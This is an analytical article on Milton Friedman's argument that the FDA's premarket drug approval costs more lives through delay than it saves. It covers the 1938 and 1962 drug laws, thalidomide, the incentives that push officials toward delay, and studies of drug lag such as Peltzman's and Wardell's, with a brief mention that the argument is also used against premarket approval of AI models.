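# Milton Friedman's critique of the FDA and its use against AI regulation

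## The 1962 drug law and what Friedman wrote about it

Milton Friedman (1912–2006) was a Nobel Prize-winning American economist and one of the best-known advocates of free markets in the twentieth century. In 1973 he argued in his *Newsweek* column that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, does more harm by holding back good drugs than good by stopping bad ones. He reasoned that an official who approves a harmful drug faces public disgrace, while hardly anyone notices the deaths that follow when an official delays a useful one. He and his wife, the economist Rose Friedman, restated the case in *Free to Choose* (1980). The argument has since become a standard one against premarket approval, meaning any rule that keeps a product off the market until an authority has cleared it. Opponents of premarket approval for AI models now use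 it too.

Friedman claimed that officials lean towards delay, that the delay kills more people than it saves, and that the government should therefore abolish the FDA. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the other two. All three grew out of a dispute over a drug law that Congress passed in 1962, and they are hard to judge without knowing what that law changed.

### The 1938 act

The FDA dates back to a 1906 act that dealt mostly with food inspection and the labelling of patent medicines. Its power over new drugs came from the response to a mass poisoning in 1937, when a chemist dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a solvent so that patients who could not take capsules could drink it. The mixture killed 107 patients. Congress responded with the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), which required a manufacturer to file an application with evidence that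 a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object in time, the application took effect automatically and the company could start selling the drug.

Under section 505 of the act, an application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government postponed the date, which it could do until the 180th day at the latest. So accounts differ on how much time the agency had. The political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), gives sixty days. Friedman and Friedman give 180, as does the libertarian magazine Reason, in *Drug Regulations* (1973).

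The act left two large gaps. First, the FDA could not demand evidence that a drug worked, although officials did weigh benefits informally. Seidman quotes a former FDA commissioner who testified in 1964 that a dictionary reading of "safety" would have taken insulin off the market. Second, a company could give an unapproved drug to "qualified" investigators, who could give it to patients with practically no supervision. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

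### Thalidomide

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal developed thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for anxiety, sleeplessness and morning sickness. When women took it early in pregnancy, it could stop the baby's arms and legs from growing. More than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia, had deformities as a result, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

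The American company William S. Merrell applied to sell the drug in the United States, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer. Kelsey thought the testing inadequate. Much of the file consisted of anecdotes and testimonials from doctors the company employed, and nobody had checked whether the rats in the safety tests absorbed the drug. She declared the application incomplete rather than rejecting it, which kept the sixty-day review period from running out, and she kept asking for more data until news of the deformities came from abroad and Merrell withdrew the application. In August 1962 President Kennedy gave her a medal.

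Kelsey had not discovered the link to birth defects, and the Cato Institute article may be right that the FDA would probably have approved the drug in the end. Seidman, who was more sympathetic to regulation, also attributed the escape to luck and a dedication that no system should count on. But Kelsey's demand for better evidence delayed approval long enough for others to discover the link.

The drug reached Americans anyway, through the exemption for testing. About 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, at least 624 of them pregnant. Seidman gives the number of American victims as 10, the Cato Institute article gives 12, and the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* gives 17. Seidman counts only babies whose mothers took tablets from domestic sources in the first three months of pregnancy, so the FDA's higher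 figure probably includes babies whose mothers got the drug abroad. The Cato Institute article does not explain its number.

### What Congress added in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry before anyone in Washington had heard of thalidomide. According to the introduction to an FDA oral history of the 1962 law, he mainly wanted to lower the price of prescription drugs. He also wanted shorter patents, limits on marketing and proof that drugs worked. He was making little headway, but thalidomide changed that within weeks. President Kennedy, who had opposed the bill, began to call it too weak. The final bill dropped the price controls but kept and expanded the provisions on quality, and it became law on 10 October 1962 as the Kefauver-Harris amendments ("the 1962 amendments").

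They made these main changes:

- A manufacturer must supply "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect it claims. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts.
- Automatic approval ended. However long the FDA takes, a new drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. The U.S. Congress changed the vocabulary to match: applications that had been "effective" under the old act now counted as "approved".
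- Before testing a drug on people, a company must send the FDA its laboratory results and a detailed plan for the trials. The rules also require the subjects' consent.
- Companies must report adverse reactions, tell doctors about risks as well as benefits in their advertisements, and follow good manufacturing practice. The FDA's inspectors gained wider powers.

Friedman objected to the first two. The end of automatic approval deserves more attention than it usually gets. Under the 1938 act, a drug could go on sale if officials didn't act on its application, but after 1962 their inaction kept it off the market.

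Critics of the amendments often point out, correctly, that the proof-of-efficacy rule had nothing to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, and that the FDA already had the power to refuse unsafe drugs. The Cato Institute article's further claim that the legislation would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy seems too strong for the United States, since the new controls on human testing closed the route by which thalidomide had reached 20,000 patients.

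The burden on companies did grow enormously. Seidman reproduces page counts from the manufacturer Parke-Davis, whose applications ran to 27 pages for one drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. These are different kinds of drug, and the 1962 figure suggests that part of the growth came before the amendments had taken hold.

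### The two columns and the book

Friedman's first popular book, *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), attacks many kinds of regulation, but *Activism* (2022), a Fraser Institute chapter on his public campaigns, notes that it never mentions the FDA. His interest in the agency came later, from a study by Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Peltzman compared drug development before and after the 1962 amendments and concluded that they had cost consumers far more than they had saved them.

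Friedman publicised the study in "Frustrating Drug Advancement", his *Newsweek* column of 8 January 1973, which reached about three million subscribers. Six weeks later, he wrote that the column had argued that the FDA's approval process delays and blocks useful drugs as well as harmful ones, given reasons to expect the harm to be much greater than the benefit, and presented Peltzman's figures as decisive confirmation. The column also proposed abolishing the agency, though accounts differ slightly on how firmly. *Reason*, which was sympathetic to Friedman, reported a suggestion that "perhaps" the FDA should go, while the Fraser Institute chapter describes a call for abolition.

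Friedman's column *Barking Cats*, published on 19 February 1973, replied to readers who worked in pharmaceuticals and had written to him about their own frustrations. By his account, most of them agreed with his diagnosis but wanted to keep the FDA with altered powers. He told them that wanting an FDA that behaved as they wished was like wanting a cat on condition that it barked. He argued that an agency's behaviour follows from its constitution, so reformers cannot keep the agency and change how it behaves. The column is also in *An Economist's Protest*, a 1975 collection of his journalism.

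*Free to Choose* accompanied a ten-part television series and gave the argument its fullest form. The FDA pages are in chapter 7, "Who Protects the Consumer?", after a long attack on the commission that regulated railways and trucking. They combine the history of the drug laws, Peltzman's study, a comparison of the drugs available in Britain and America, the reasoning about officials' incentives, and much of "Barking Cats". The Friedmans say that nobody can disagree with the aims of the 1962 amendments, but they object that one good aim conflicts with another: "Safety and caution in one direction can mean death in another." In 2020 the Minnesota think tank American Experiment reprinted the pages in *Milton Friedman on the FDA* as a comment on the regulation of Covid-19 tests and masks.

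People who retell the argument often borrow a distinction from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat. In his 1850 essay "What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen", a shopkeeper's son breaks a window. Onlookers take comfort in the six francs of work that the repair brings the glazier, but they overlook the shoes or the book that the shopkeeper would have bought with that money. Bastiat argued that anyone judging a policy must count the benefits it prevents as well as its visible effects. In drug regulation, the seen harm is a patient's injury from an approved medicine, and the unseen harm is the death of a patient who needed a medicine not yet on sale.

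Friedman's argument closely resembles Bastiat's, but neither "Barking Cats" nor the FDA pages of *Free to Choose* mention Bastiat or use his phrase. The arguments also differ in substance. Bastiat's onlookers make a reasoning mistake that a better economist could correct, whereas Friedman's official may understand the unseen harm and still have good personal reasons to avoid the seen one.

### Abolition and "consumer sovereignty"

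Friedman's proposals varied. After the passage on barking cats, *Free to Choose* concedes that effective reform is not impossible if it takes account of the pressures on officials, and adds that the FDA did far less harm before 1962. He was blunter in correspondence published in 1993 and reproduced in *Quotations*, a compendium of economists' judgments about the FDA: "No more regulation of drugs. Not of any kind. Period." Yet in an interview that Econlib had excerpted by early 2004, he proposed returning to the older arrangement, in which the FDA certifies safety and the market judges whether a drug works, though he remarked that even certifying safety "itself raises difficulties". Most likely, abolition was his first choice, and repeal of the efficacy rule was the change he thought worth fighting for.

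These two proposals need different evidence. Peltzman compared the years before 1962 with the years after, and the FDA reviewed drugs for safety in both periods. A finding that the amendments did harm therefore supports repealing them, but it cannot show that having no review would be better than the 1938 system. In later work, Peltzman suggested that the old safety rule was already too cautious if his estimates of the gains from exceptional drugs and the losses from dangerous ones were "at all reasonable".

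The FDA has also been more open to change than the cat comparison implies. The Fraser Institute chapter notes that drug companies have helped pay for faster reviews since 1992 and that the agency sped up approvals at the height of the AIDS epidemic. It gives Friedman much of the credit but acknowledges that these reforms went against his most pessimistic expectations.

In his January 1973 column, Friedman proposed that "consumer sovereignty", the principle that buyers' own choices should decide what sells, protect patients in place of the FDA, according to the journalist Morton Mintz in *What the media left out in their obit on Milton Friedman*. Mintz, who had broken the story of Kelsey and thalidomide in the *Washington Post* in 1962, thought the advice "foolish and dangerous". He wrote that neither the mothers who took thalidomide nor the doctors who prescribed it had any inkling of what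 it could do. Buyers of a carcinogen cannot learn from experience in time either, because it may take twenty or thirty years to produce a cancer. Mintz adds that Friedman declined an invitation to defend his proposal before a Senate subcommittee.

*Free to Choose* had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that sellers have strong reasons of their own to be careful. Manufacturers began safety testing after the 1937 poisonings because they had seen what liability could cost them, and the makers of thalidomide paid "many tens of millions of dollars in damages". The Friedmans also quote Peltzman's finding that market penalties on sellers of ineffective drugs before 1962 were severe enough to leave a regulator little to improve. But they use this finding to answer a question about dangerous drugs, for which the passage's only evidence is the thalidomide damages.

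Seidman doubted that either liability or reputation was enough. He argued that the patient was not sovereign in this market, because a doctor chose the drug and did not bear the consequences of taking it. The doctor relied on what the manufacturer said, and injured patients had difficulty suing the makers of prescription drugs. He pointed to Latin America, where regulation was lighter and companies generally made larger claims for their drugs and disclosed fewer hazards than in the United States.

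Damages also deter only the harms that a seller could have found. Merrell did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, and two drug researchers quoted in the Cato Institute article believe that even the tests required after 1962 would have missed the danger, because laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed it. If they are right, a regulator's tests would have done no better than a careful company's, and Americans were protected because Kelsey's questions delayed the drug for months while women in other countries took it.

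## Why an official who fears blame would delay good drugs

Friedman and Friedman ask readers to imagine themselves as the FDA official who must decide whether to approve a new drug. The official can wrongly approve a harmful or useless drug, or wrongly refuse or delay one that would have done more good than harm. Patients can die from either mistake, and an official who thought only of them would weigh those deaths equally.

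The public blames officials more for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. Newspapers can photograph the victims of a bad drug and name the official who approved it. The victims of a wrongful delay die of the disease they already had, and their families usually don't know that a drug could have helped. The Friedmans expected complaints about a delay only from the manufacturer, whom everyone would dismiss as greedy, and from a few of the chemists and doctors who had worked on the drug. This gap between the penalties for wrongful approval and wrongful delay is the blame asymmetry. The Friedmans thought it would lead anyone in the job, even someone who was neither lazy nor malicious, to ask for more evidence than patients' interests justify. According to a commentary quoted in *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank,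 FDA staff learned from Kelsey's medal that they gain no credit for the lives they save by acting quickly.

### From blame to fewer new drugs

Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, saw this fear in his supervisor. In the early 1980s, Miller's team was ready to recommend approval of a genetically engineered human insulin four months after receiving the application, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The story appears in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website critical of the agency. It is a critic's memory of a single supervisor, but it describes a motive that the Friedmans could only infer.

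If many officials behave like this, companies must run longer and more expensive trials with less certainty of approval. Research becomes less profitable, so companies do less of it. The Friedmans add that drugs already on sale face fewer new rivals, and that the remaining research shifts towards the least controversial projects, which are also the least original. Companies never develop some drugs because approval costs too much. This harm, called drug loss, is even harder to see than delay because nobody can identify the drugs that would have been developed.

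Some evidence suggests that officials ask companies for more when political pressure rises. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive reported complaints in the mid-2000s that a "scared-safe" FDA was sending more "approvable" letters, which tell a company that its drug could be approved if it meets further conditions. Chris Milne, a researcher at Tufts University, counted 35 such letters between 2001 and 2004, which delayed approval by an average of 20 months. The agency then sent 36 in less than two years, starting in January 2006. But these counts don't show whether officials were trying to avoid criticism or had good reasons to want more safety data.

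It is also hard to determine how much of the cost of testing is due to the FDA. Alexander Schmidt, a cardiologist who ran the agency from 1973 to 1976, said in a 1985 oral history interview that many companies could not do much less testing even if the FDA disappeared. Their lawyers would then decide when a drug was ready, and might demand more tests than the agency did because they feared lawsuits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, which is hostile to the FDA, also grants that much clinical testing would happen without regulation, but argues that the rules make development much slower and more expensive.

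The prediction about competition seems stronger. Large companies know how to deal with the FDA and can spread the expense over many products, so the same rules burden newcomers more. Large companies can benefit from this without corrupting anyone. In *Protection without Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004) used a mathematical model to examine whether a regulator that no company controls might still protect larger firms. One possible reason is that officials learn from experience and deal with larger firms more often.

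### When the extra trial is worth it

Whether the official's caution does harm depends on the drug. Suppose a new drug has a 10% chance of being dangerous and killing 5,000 people before the FDA withdraws it, and a 90% chance of being safe and saving 1,000 lives a year. One more year of trials would show whether it is safe.

The trial prevents 500 expected deaths (10% of 5,000). It also keeps a probably good drug from patients for a year, which causes 900 expected deaths (90% of 1,000). An impartial judge approves the drug now, because waiting would cause 400 more expected deaths than it prevents. An official who counts each visible death ten times treats the 500 deaths as 5,000, which is more than 900, and orders the trial. A much milder bias would lead to the same decision, since the official orders the trial whenever a visible death counts for more than 1.8 invisible ones.

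The outcome changes with the number of people the drug might kill:

| Deaths if the drug is dangerous | Expected deaths the trial prevents | Expected lives the trial costs | Impartial judge | Official who counts visible deaths ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 900 | Approves now | Approves now |
| 5,000 | 500 | 900 | Approves now | Orders the trial |
| 12,000 | 1,200 | 900 | Orders the trial | Orders the trial |

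The impartial judge orders the trial only if the drug might kill more than 9,000 people, since 10% of 9,000 is 900. The biased official orders it if the drug might kill more than 900. Bias therefore changes the decision only when the possible deaths fall between those numbers, so proving that officials fear blame does not prove that any particular delay was wrong. If a six-month trial were enough to settle the question, 450 people would die waiting instead of 900, and the impartial judge would order the trial even if the drug might kill only 5,000.

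The withdrawal rate for approved drugs is a poor guide to whether a 10% risk is a high estimate for a drug that skipped its last year of trials, because approved drugs have already passed the FDA's checks. The review *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* cites a finding that less than 2% of the drugs the agency approved between 1950 and 2011 were later taken off the market.

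In real disputes, the two sides rarely agree on how many people a drug would help or harm. Between 1967 and 1976 the FDA held back various beta blockers, drugs that can prevent deaths after a heart attack. Donald Kennedy, a later commissioner, defended the delay by arguing that some beta blockers might cause tumours and that very many patients would take them for years. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who studied drug regulation, replied that the side effects were trivial compared with the deaths the drugs could have prevented. Both an impartial judge who expected enough tumours and an official who feared the headlines would have given Kennedy's reasons, so we can distinguish them only by estimating the lives at stake on each side.

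### Who puts pressure on the FDA

The best-known evidence for the blame asymmetry is a remark Schmidt made as commissioner, which Seidman traces to Senate hearings in 1974. He said the agency could not find "one instance where a Congressional hearing investigated the failure of FDA" to approve a new drug, but had given up counting the hearings that criticised approvals. In a longer version quoted in *Deadly Overcaution*, he added that the message to staff "could not be clearer": approving a controversial drug would probably bring an investigation, while refusing it would not.

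Schmidt was hardly a neutral witness, since senators were attacking his agency at the time for being too friendly to industry. Congress could also press for a drug's approval without holding a hearing, and Seidman notes that congressional interest probably helped L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. Still, Schmidt's count of hearings is easy to check, and Seidman does not dispute it.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought the stronger pressure on the FDA was to approve drugs. At the same hearings, Senator Edward Kennedy asked him whether the drug industry and consumer groups pressed the agency equally hard, and Nader answered that industry's pressure was 1,000 times greater. The number is rhetorical, but the argument behind it is serious, because companies deal with the FDA constantly and always want approval, while a congressional hearing is temporary.

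Events inside the agency gave Nader some support. Eleven FDA scientists testified that their superiors backed them when they recommended approval and harassed them when they questioned a drug's safety or effectiveness. A government investigation reported in 1977 that senior officials had sidelined reviewers who took an adversarial stance towards drug companies, sometimes illegally. The investigators concluded that the officials themselves believed approvals should come more easily, and did not find that industry dominated the agency. These reviewers were penalized for caution, which is awkward for the Friedmans' account. Yet Congress responded by investigating the officials who had made approval easier, much as one would expect from Schmidt's remark.

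In his 1985 interview Schmidt recalled joking that, taken together, the criticisms meant he must be running an agency that took forever to approve very bad drugs. He also repeated an FDA saying that equal criticism from both sides means the agency is probably about where it should be. That does not follow, because if the victims of delay are mostly silent, as the Friedmans argue, equal criticism would suggest that delay does more harm than lax approval.

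Patients sometimes speak up, however. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Daniel Carpenter tested statistically what affects the FDA's review times, controlling for clinical differences between drugs. The FDA reviewed a drug faster when the disease it treated received more media coverage, and when the richest organisation representing patients with that disease had more money. Review times did not change with the party or ideology of the president, the majority in Congress or the committees that oversee the agency.

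Carpenter's results support the Friedmans' view that officials respond to publicity, but undermine the assumption that publicity always favours delay. They also suggest that the bias towards delay varies by disease and should be worst where patients are poor, scattered or unaware that a treatment is coming. The finding about party weakens Schmidt's argument less than it seems to, because a change of majority would make no difference if both parties punish bad approvals and ignore delays.

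The AIDS crisis shows that organised patients can push the FDA to move faster. In October 1988 activists demonstrated at its headquarters. According to *Deadly Overcaution*, this was the first time the agency's "victims" had confronted it as a group. In response to the crisis, the FDA gave patients easier access to experimental drugs before approval, let individuals import limited amounts of unapproved foreign drugs, and began to accept data from community-based trials. It had also reviewed AZT, the first AIDS drug, in a record 107 days. The Competitive Enterprise Institute dismisses these changes as minor and attributes them to the political power of gay Americans, which patients with most other deadly diseases lack. That explanation fits Carpenter's statistics well.

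Seidman's account of the psychology helps explain why these patients succeeded. He observed that people will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little on mine safety, because they can identify the miner. Usually no one can identify the people harmed by a drug's absence, but a patient who knows about an experimental treatment and cannot get it is much more like the trapped miner.

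Rare diseases have recently produced many such patients, and the FDA has taken much public blame for refusing or delaying their treatments. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board continued a series of attacks on the agency for blocking therapies for late-stage melanoma, a skin cancer, and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, according to Raw Story's *'Kill shots'* (2026). The same month, *The FDA keeps breaking its word to dying patients* (Cover, 2026) accused officials of reversals that were stalling treatments, including one from the company uniQure for Huntington's disease. By then the office that reviews gene and cell therapies had become a "battleground" over how flexible the FDA should be, according to *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down* (Gardner, 2026). In October the agency announced a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs,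 described as part of a wider "reset" in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026).

The Friedmans asked who would ever know about a wrongful delay, but in 2026 readers of a national newspaper learned of possible cases from opinion columns. The columns cannot settle whether these treatments work, and the timing does not prove that criticism led to the new plan.

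### Whether the agency can change

The argument in "Barking Cats" also implies that replacing the agency's staff would not reform it. *Free to Choose* describes reformers' basic error as thinking that they need only "turn the rascals out". If that is right, the agency should behave much the same whoever works there, as long as the law stays the same.

The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several staff members told Seidman that one official was responsible. He distrusted whatever drug companies told him and thought that doctors had enough drugs already. One colleague called both attitudes sound but said that he "carried them to extremes". From 1970 the agency's managers began to clear the bottleneck. They later transferred staff and reorganised the work, and approvals followed. In 1974 Wardell, until then a severe critic, told the Senate that the FDA had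 improved markedly. Schmidt later said that breaking up the cardiovascular division "did accomplish something".

The 1962 amendments were in force throughout, so they cannot by themselves explain why the approvals stopped and then resumed. *Free to Choose* hints at another cause by quoting Wardell's comment that the shortage of new heart drugs matched "known organizational problems" at the FDA. Two pages later, the Friedmans argue that the agency's faults do not lie with its people.

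Friedman could still reasonably reply that one stubborn official was able to hold up a whole class of drugs for years only because the 1962 amendments had ended automatic approval and let officials demand proof that a drug worked. On this view, the law gave such officials the power to delay drugs, and which drugs they delayed was a matter of chance.

The FDA's recent upheavals offer Friedman more support. Marty Makary, who resigned as commissioner in May 2026, had created a programme of vouchers for very fast reviews. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have quietly shelved it by November. Makary was able to speed up some decisions without a new law, but the change barely outlasted his tenure. The reversal may be due to the way the agency is set up, or equally to its new managers.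 The FDA had by then gone through almost two years of turnover in its top ranks, and the programme was controversial for reasons of its own.

The reform of 1992 is a better test because Congress changed the incentives and left most of the law alone. Reviews had averaged about two and a half years since 1980, according to Mary Olson (2002) of Yale University. AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies were complaining. Under the *Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, companies began to pay fees that let the FDA expand its review staff. In return, the agency was to work faster and meet deadlines, which let anyone count the late reviews that most people would not have noticed before.

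Reviews became faster. Companies still had to prove their drugs were safe and effective, and the FDA still had to approve them, so Congress had changed how the agency behaved without abolishing it. This contradicts "Barking Cats", though not the later concession in *Free to Choose* that some reforms can work.

But deadlines also put pressure on officials. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) compared the dates of FDA approvals with the drugs' later safety records. It found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then went on to have more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Some of this may reflect the drugs themselves, because reviewers probably take longest over difficult cases. But the same pattern could also appear if officials sometimes cut their deliberations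 short for fear of missing a deadline.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* is more favorable, reporting that the fees reduced delay and that the proportion of drugs later withdrawn did not rise. Both findings can be true, because the overall rate can stay the same while drugs approved in a hurry are riskier. Even a somewhat higher risk could be worth accepting if patients gained enough from the earlier approvals.

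## What studies of drug lag found

To show that delay kills more people than it saves, researchers have to estimate which drugs patients went without, for how long, and what those drugs would have done for them. They have mostly compared the years before and after 1962, or measured drug lag, which is how much later a drug reaches patients in one country than in another.

### Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman built a statistical model of how many new chemical entities companies introduced in the United States each year and fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962. A new chemical entity is a drug whose active ingredient nobody has marketed before, so the count leaves out new mixtures and forms of old drugs. The most important of the model's three variables was the size of the prescription drug market two years earlier, because a large market encouraged research and a new drug took about two years to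 develop at the time.

The model matched the real numbers closely up to 1962, so Peltzman used it to estimate how many new drugs would have been introduced afterwards without the amendments. It predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year, while companies introduced about 16, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a page on a website critical of the agency.

The harm from losing 25 drugs a year depends on whether those drugs would have worked. Peltzman inferred drugs' quality from demand rather than judging each drug individually. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have started high and fallen as doctors discovered that it did not work. He compared estimated demand shortly after launch with estimated demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that patients had wasted little money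 on ineffective drugs, so there was little waste for the efficacy rule to prevent.

Peltzman also found that initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962. Seidman explains that Peltzman attributed the drop to the new limits on what companies could claim, and counted it as a loss because better-informed doctors would have bought more. A supporter of the amendments could say that doctors bought less because they heard fewer false claims. Peltzman could reject that explanation only because he had already concluded that the earlier demand was not inflated, so both results depend on the same test.

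He estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. But they lost $300–400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and about $50 million because older drugs faced less competition and so had higher prices. This left a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

These sums measure consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. *Reason* later described the $300–400 million as a cost in sickness and death, but Seidman's account does not support that reading. Peltzman treated safety separately and much more tentatively. He estimated that delaying a major advance, such as the first effective tuberculosis drug, by two years would cost about $1 billion, while preventing a typical drug disaster would save about $100 million. *Reason* reports that he thought such a delay at least as likely as the prevention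 of such a disaster. Yet he thought it safest to conclude that the amendments had so far neither brought significant safety benefits nor held back any extraordinary advance. His firmest estimates are therefore little evidence of whether the FDA was causing deaths.

### The Nelson hearings

Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin held five days of hearings in February and March 1973, soon after Friedman's column appeared. His staff openly saw them as a chance to refute Peltzman and Friedman. The FDA told the senators that innovation had begun to decline before 1962. Peltzman had already allowed for this. His model tied the number of new drugs to growth in demand, and the FDA did not respond to his finding that this relationship changed with the 1962 amendments.

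A better version of the objection is that something else may have changed at the same time as the amendments. Dale Gieringer notes in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985) that new drugs also became scarcer abroad, and that companies may have become more careful on their own because thalidomide had frightened the public. Gieringer was a policy consultant at Stanford University and a critic of the FDA, so he had no motive to look for faults in Peltzman's work.

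Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain as a control for the United States. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries but fell considerably further in the United States. That suggests the amendments caused part of the American decline and that Peltzman was wrong to blame them for all of it. However, Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide, and stricter American rules could have discouraged research in Britain too, because drug companies everywhere hoped to sell to Americans. Both would make the effect of the amendments look smaller than it was. Using only data from the 1970s, the economist Steven Wiggins estimated that regulation cut the rate of new drug introductions by 60%.

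The FDA's other main defence was that the total number of new drugs did not matter. By its count, "truly important" drugs had appeared at about the same rate for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the criteria for importance were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a statistically significant shift.

Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that the British had and Americans lacked. Peltzman said that he was not a pharmacologist and that his case depended as much on drugs nobody had developed, which he could not name. He did mention two beta blockers, practolol and oxprenolol. The FDA's witness had already testified that he knew of no such drug that was "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this testimony was nearly a tautology, since the FDA would hardly consider a drug known to be safe and effective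 unless it thought the evidence justified approval.

The agency had also claimed that every condition treatable with drugs could be treated as well in America as anywhere else. In September 1974 Richard Crout, the head of its Bureau of Drugs, told another Senate hearing that "we would modify that statement today". He acknowledged that some drugs available only abroad had potential advantages in effectiveness, safety and convenience, and he called any lag in important drugs an inevitable result of American legal standards. He still opposed repealing the amendments. His testimony confirms that a lag existed but doesn't establish how many patients it harmed.

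### Were the older drugs any good?

Nelson also attacked Peltzman's use of demand. He cited a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should hardly use it. Peltzman answered that a drug with real merit ought to sell better than the average drug, but that he was not claiming sales prove merit.

His test for ineffective drugs remains flawed despite that reply. Steady demand over four years shows that a drug worked only if doctors would have noticed when it didn't. Patients often recover without treatment, and a doctor who sees a few dozen cases has no comparison group. Gieringer similarly points out that worthless and even harmful patent medicines once earned fortunes.

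The 1962 amendments applied the efficacy rule to both new drugs and those approved since 1938, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the older ones. By 1984 the FDA had reached decisions on most of about 3,400 products and had found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years, which is direct evidence against the idea that the market quickly exposed drugs that did not work.

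But the review counted products, whereas Peltzman measured spending. A thousand minor products could account for a small share of sales, and many of the failures were fixed combinations of older ingredients, which his count of new chemical entities left out. "Ineffective" meant that a product lacked the kind of evidence the new law demanded, so some of those products may have worked. The review therefore weakens Peltzman's claim that there was little waste to remove, but it doesn't show that the 25 missing drugs a year would have been bad. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* quotes a 1983 research survey in which Grabowski and Vernon found that empirical work did not generally support the view that the decline was mostly in marginal or ineffective drugs.

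The same website argues that doctors can judge effectiveness without the FDA because they already do. Once the agency has approved a drug for one use, doctors may legally prescribe it for others. The economist Howard Beales found that such uses appeared in a standard medical reference work an average of 2.5 years before the FDA recognised them. This is a fair point in favour of repealing only the efficacy rule. However, Beales's average covers only uses that the FDA later recognised, so it cannot show how often doctors adopt uses that turn out to be worthless.

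### Wardell and practolol

Wardell compared the drugs themselves, which Peltzman had avoided. He listed the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, noted which were available in only one of the two countries, and examined the medical evidence on most of them. In his survey of doctors, the British considered the drugs missing from America important, while most of the Americans had not heard of them. Wardell concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained from its caution. FDA officials took this much more seriously than Peltzman's economics because Wardell argued in their own terms.

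He wanted the agency to release drugs earlier, at first to doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor them, and did not want to abolish it. In *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), Wardell and Lasagna even credited the post-1962 rules with largely ending the practice of giving new drugs to people after skimpy animal tests.

Wardell's best-known estimate is that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* dates the estimate to 1978 and repeats it without mentioning the injuries practolol had caused or its withdrawal in Britain, where it had gone on sale in 1970. *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration* (Wright, 1975) described 27 patients with dry and scarred eyes, three of whom had lost much of their sight. Others developed sclerosing peritonitis, a thickening of the membrane around the gut that could require surgery.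 The manufacturer, ICI, restricted the drug in July 1975 (Hansard, 1976), and it left clinical use in Britain that December (Mann, 2007, *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*).

Practolol, one of the two drugs that Peltzman had cited to Nelson as a loss to American patients, was off the British market within three years. In July 1976 a minister told Parliament that 14 patients who had taken it had died, 12 of them with damage to the gut (Hansard, 1976). By July 1980 ICI had received more than 2,600 claims for compensation. It had paid about 1,300 and rejected over 1,000 for lack of medical evidence of permanent injury (Hansard, 1981). In *Testing times*, Abraham and Davis (2006) call practolol the first British drug disaster since thalidomide and blame a culture of reluctant regulation.

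Wardell was probably about right on how much American heart patients stood to gain from beta blockers, although he was wrong to credit that gain to practolol. Other beta blockers also prevent deaths after a heart attack and do not cause practolol's characteristic injuries. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for that purpose and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year.

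Gieringer notes that researchers had some evidence of the benefit by 1974, and he estimates that 45,000 to 70,000 people died because of the seven-year wait. His estimate assumes that the early evidence was good enough to act on and that doctors would have acted on it at once. It also leaves out propranolol, a beta blocker sold in the United States since 1968. Doctors could legally have given it to these patients, though Gieringer says they were usually reluctant to prescribe a drug for a use the FDA had not approved.

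It is also unclear how much credit the FDA deserves for keeping practolol out of the United States. According to Gieringer, nobody applied to sell it there, and doctors discovered the side effects only after British patients had taken it for a combined 250,000 years. No premarket trial could be that large. As with thalidomide, Americans avoided harm because people elsewhere took the drug first, and a country can't rely on that if every other country is equally cautious.

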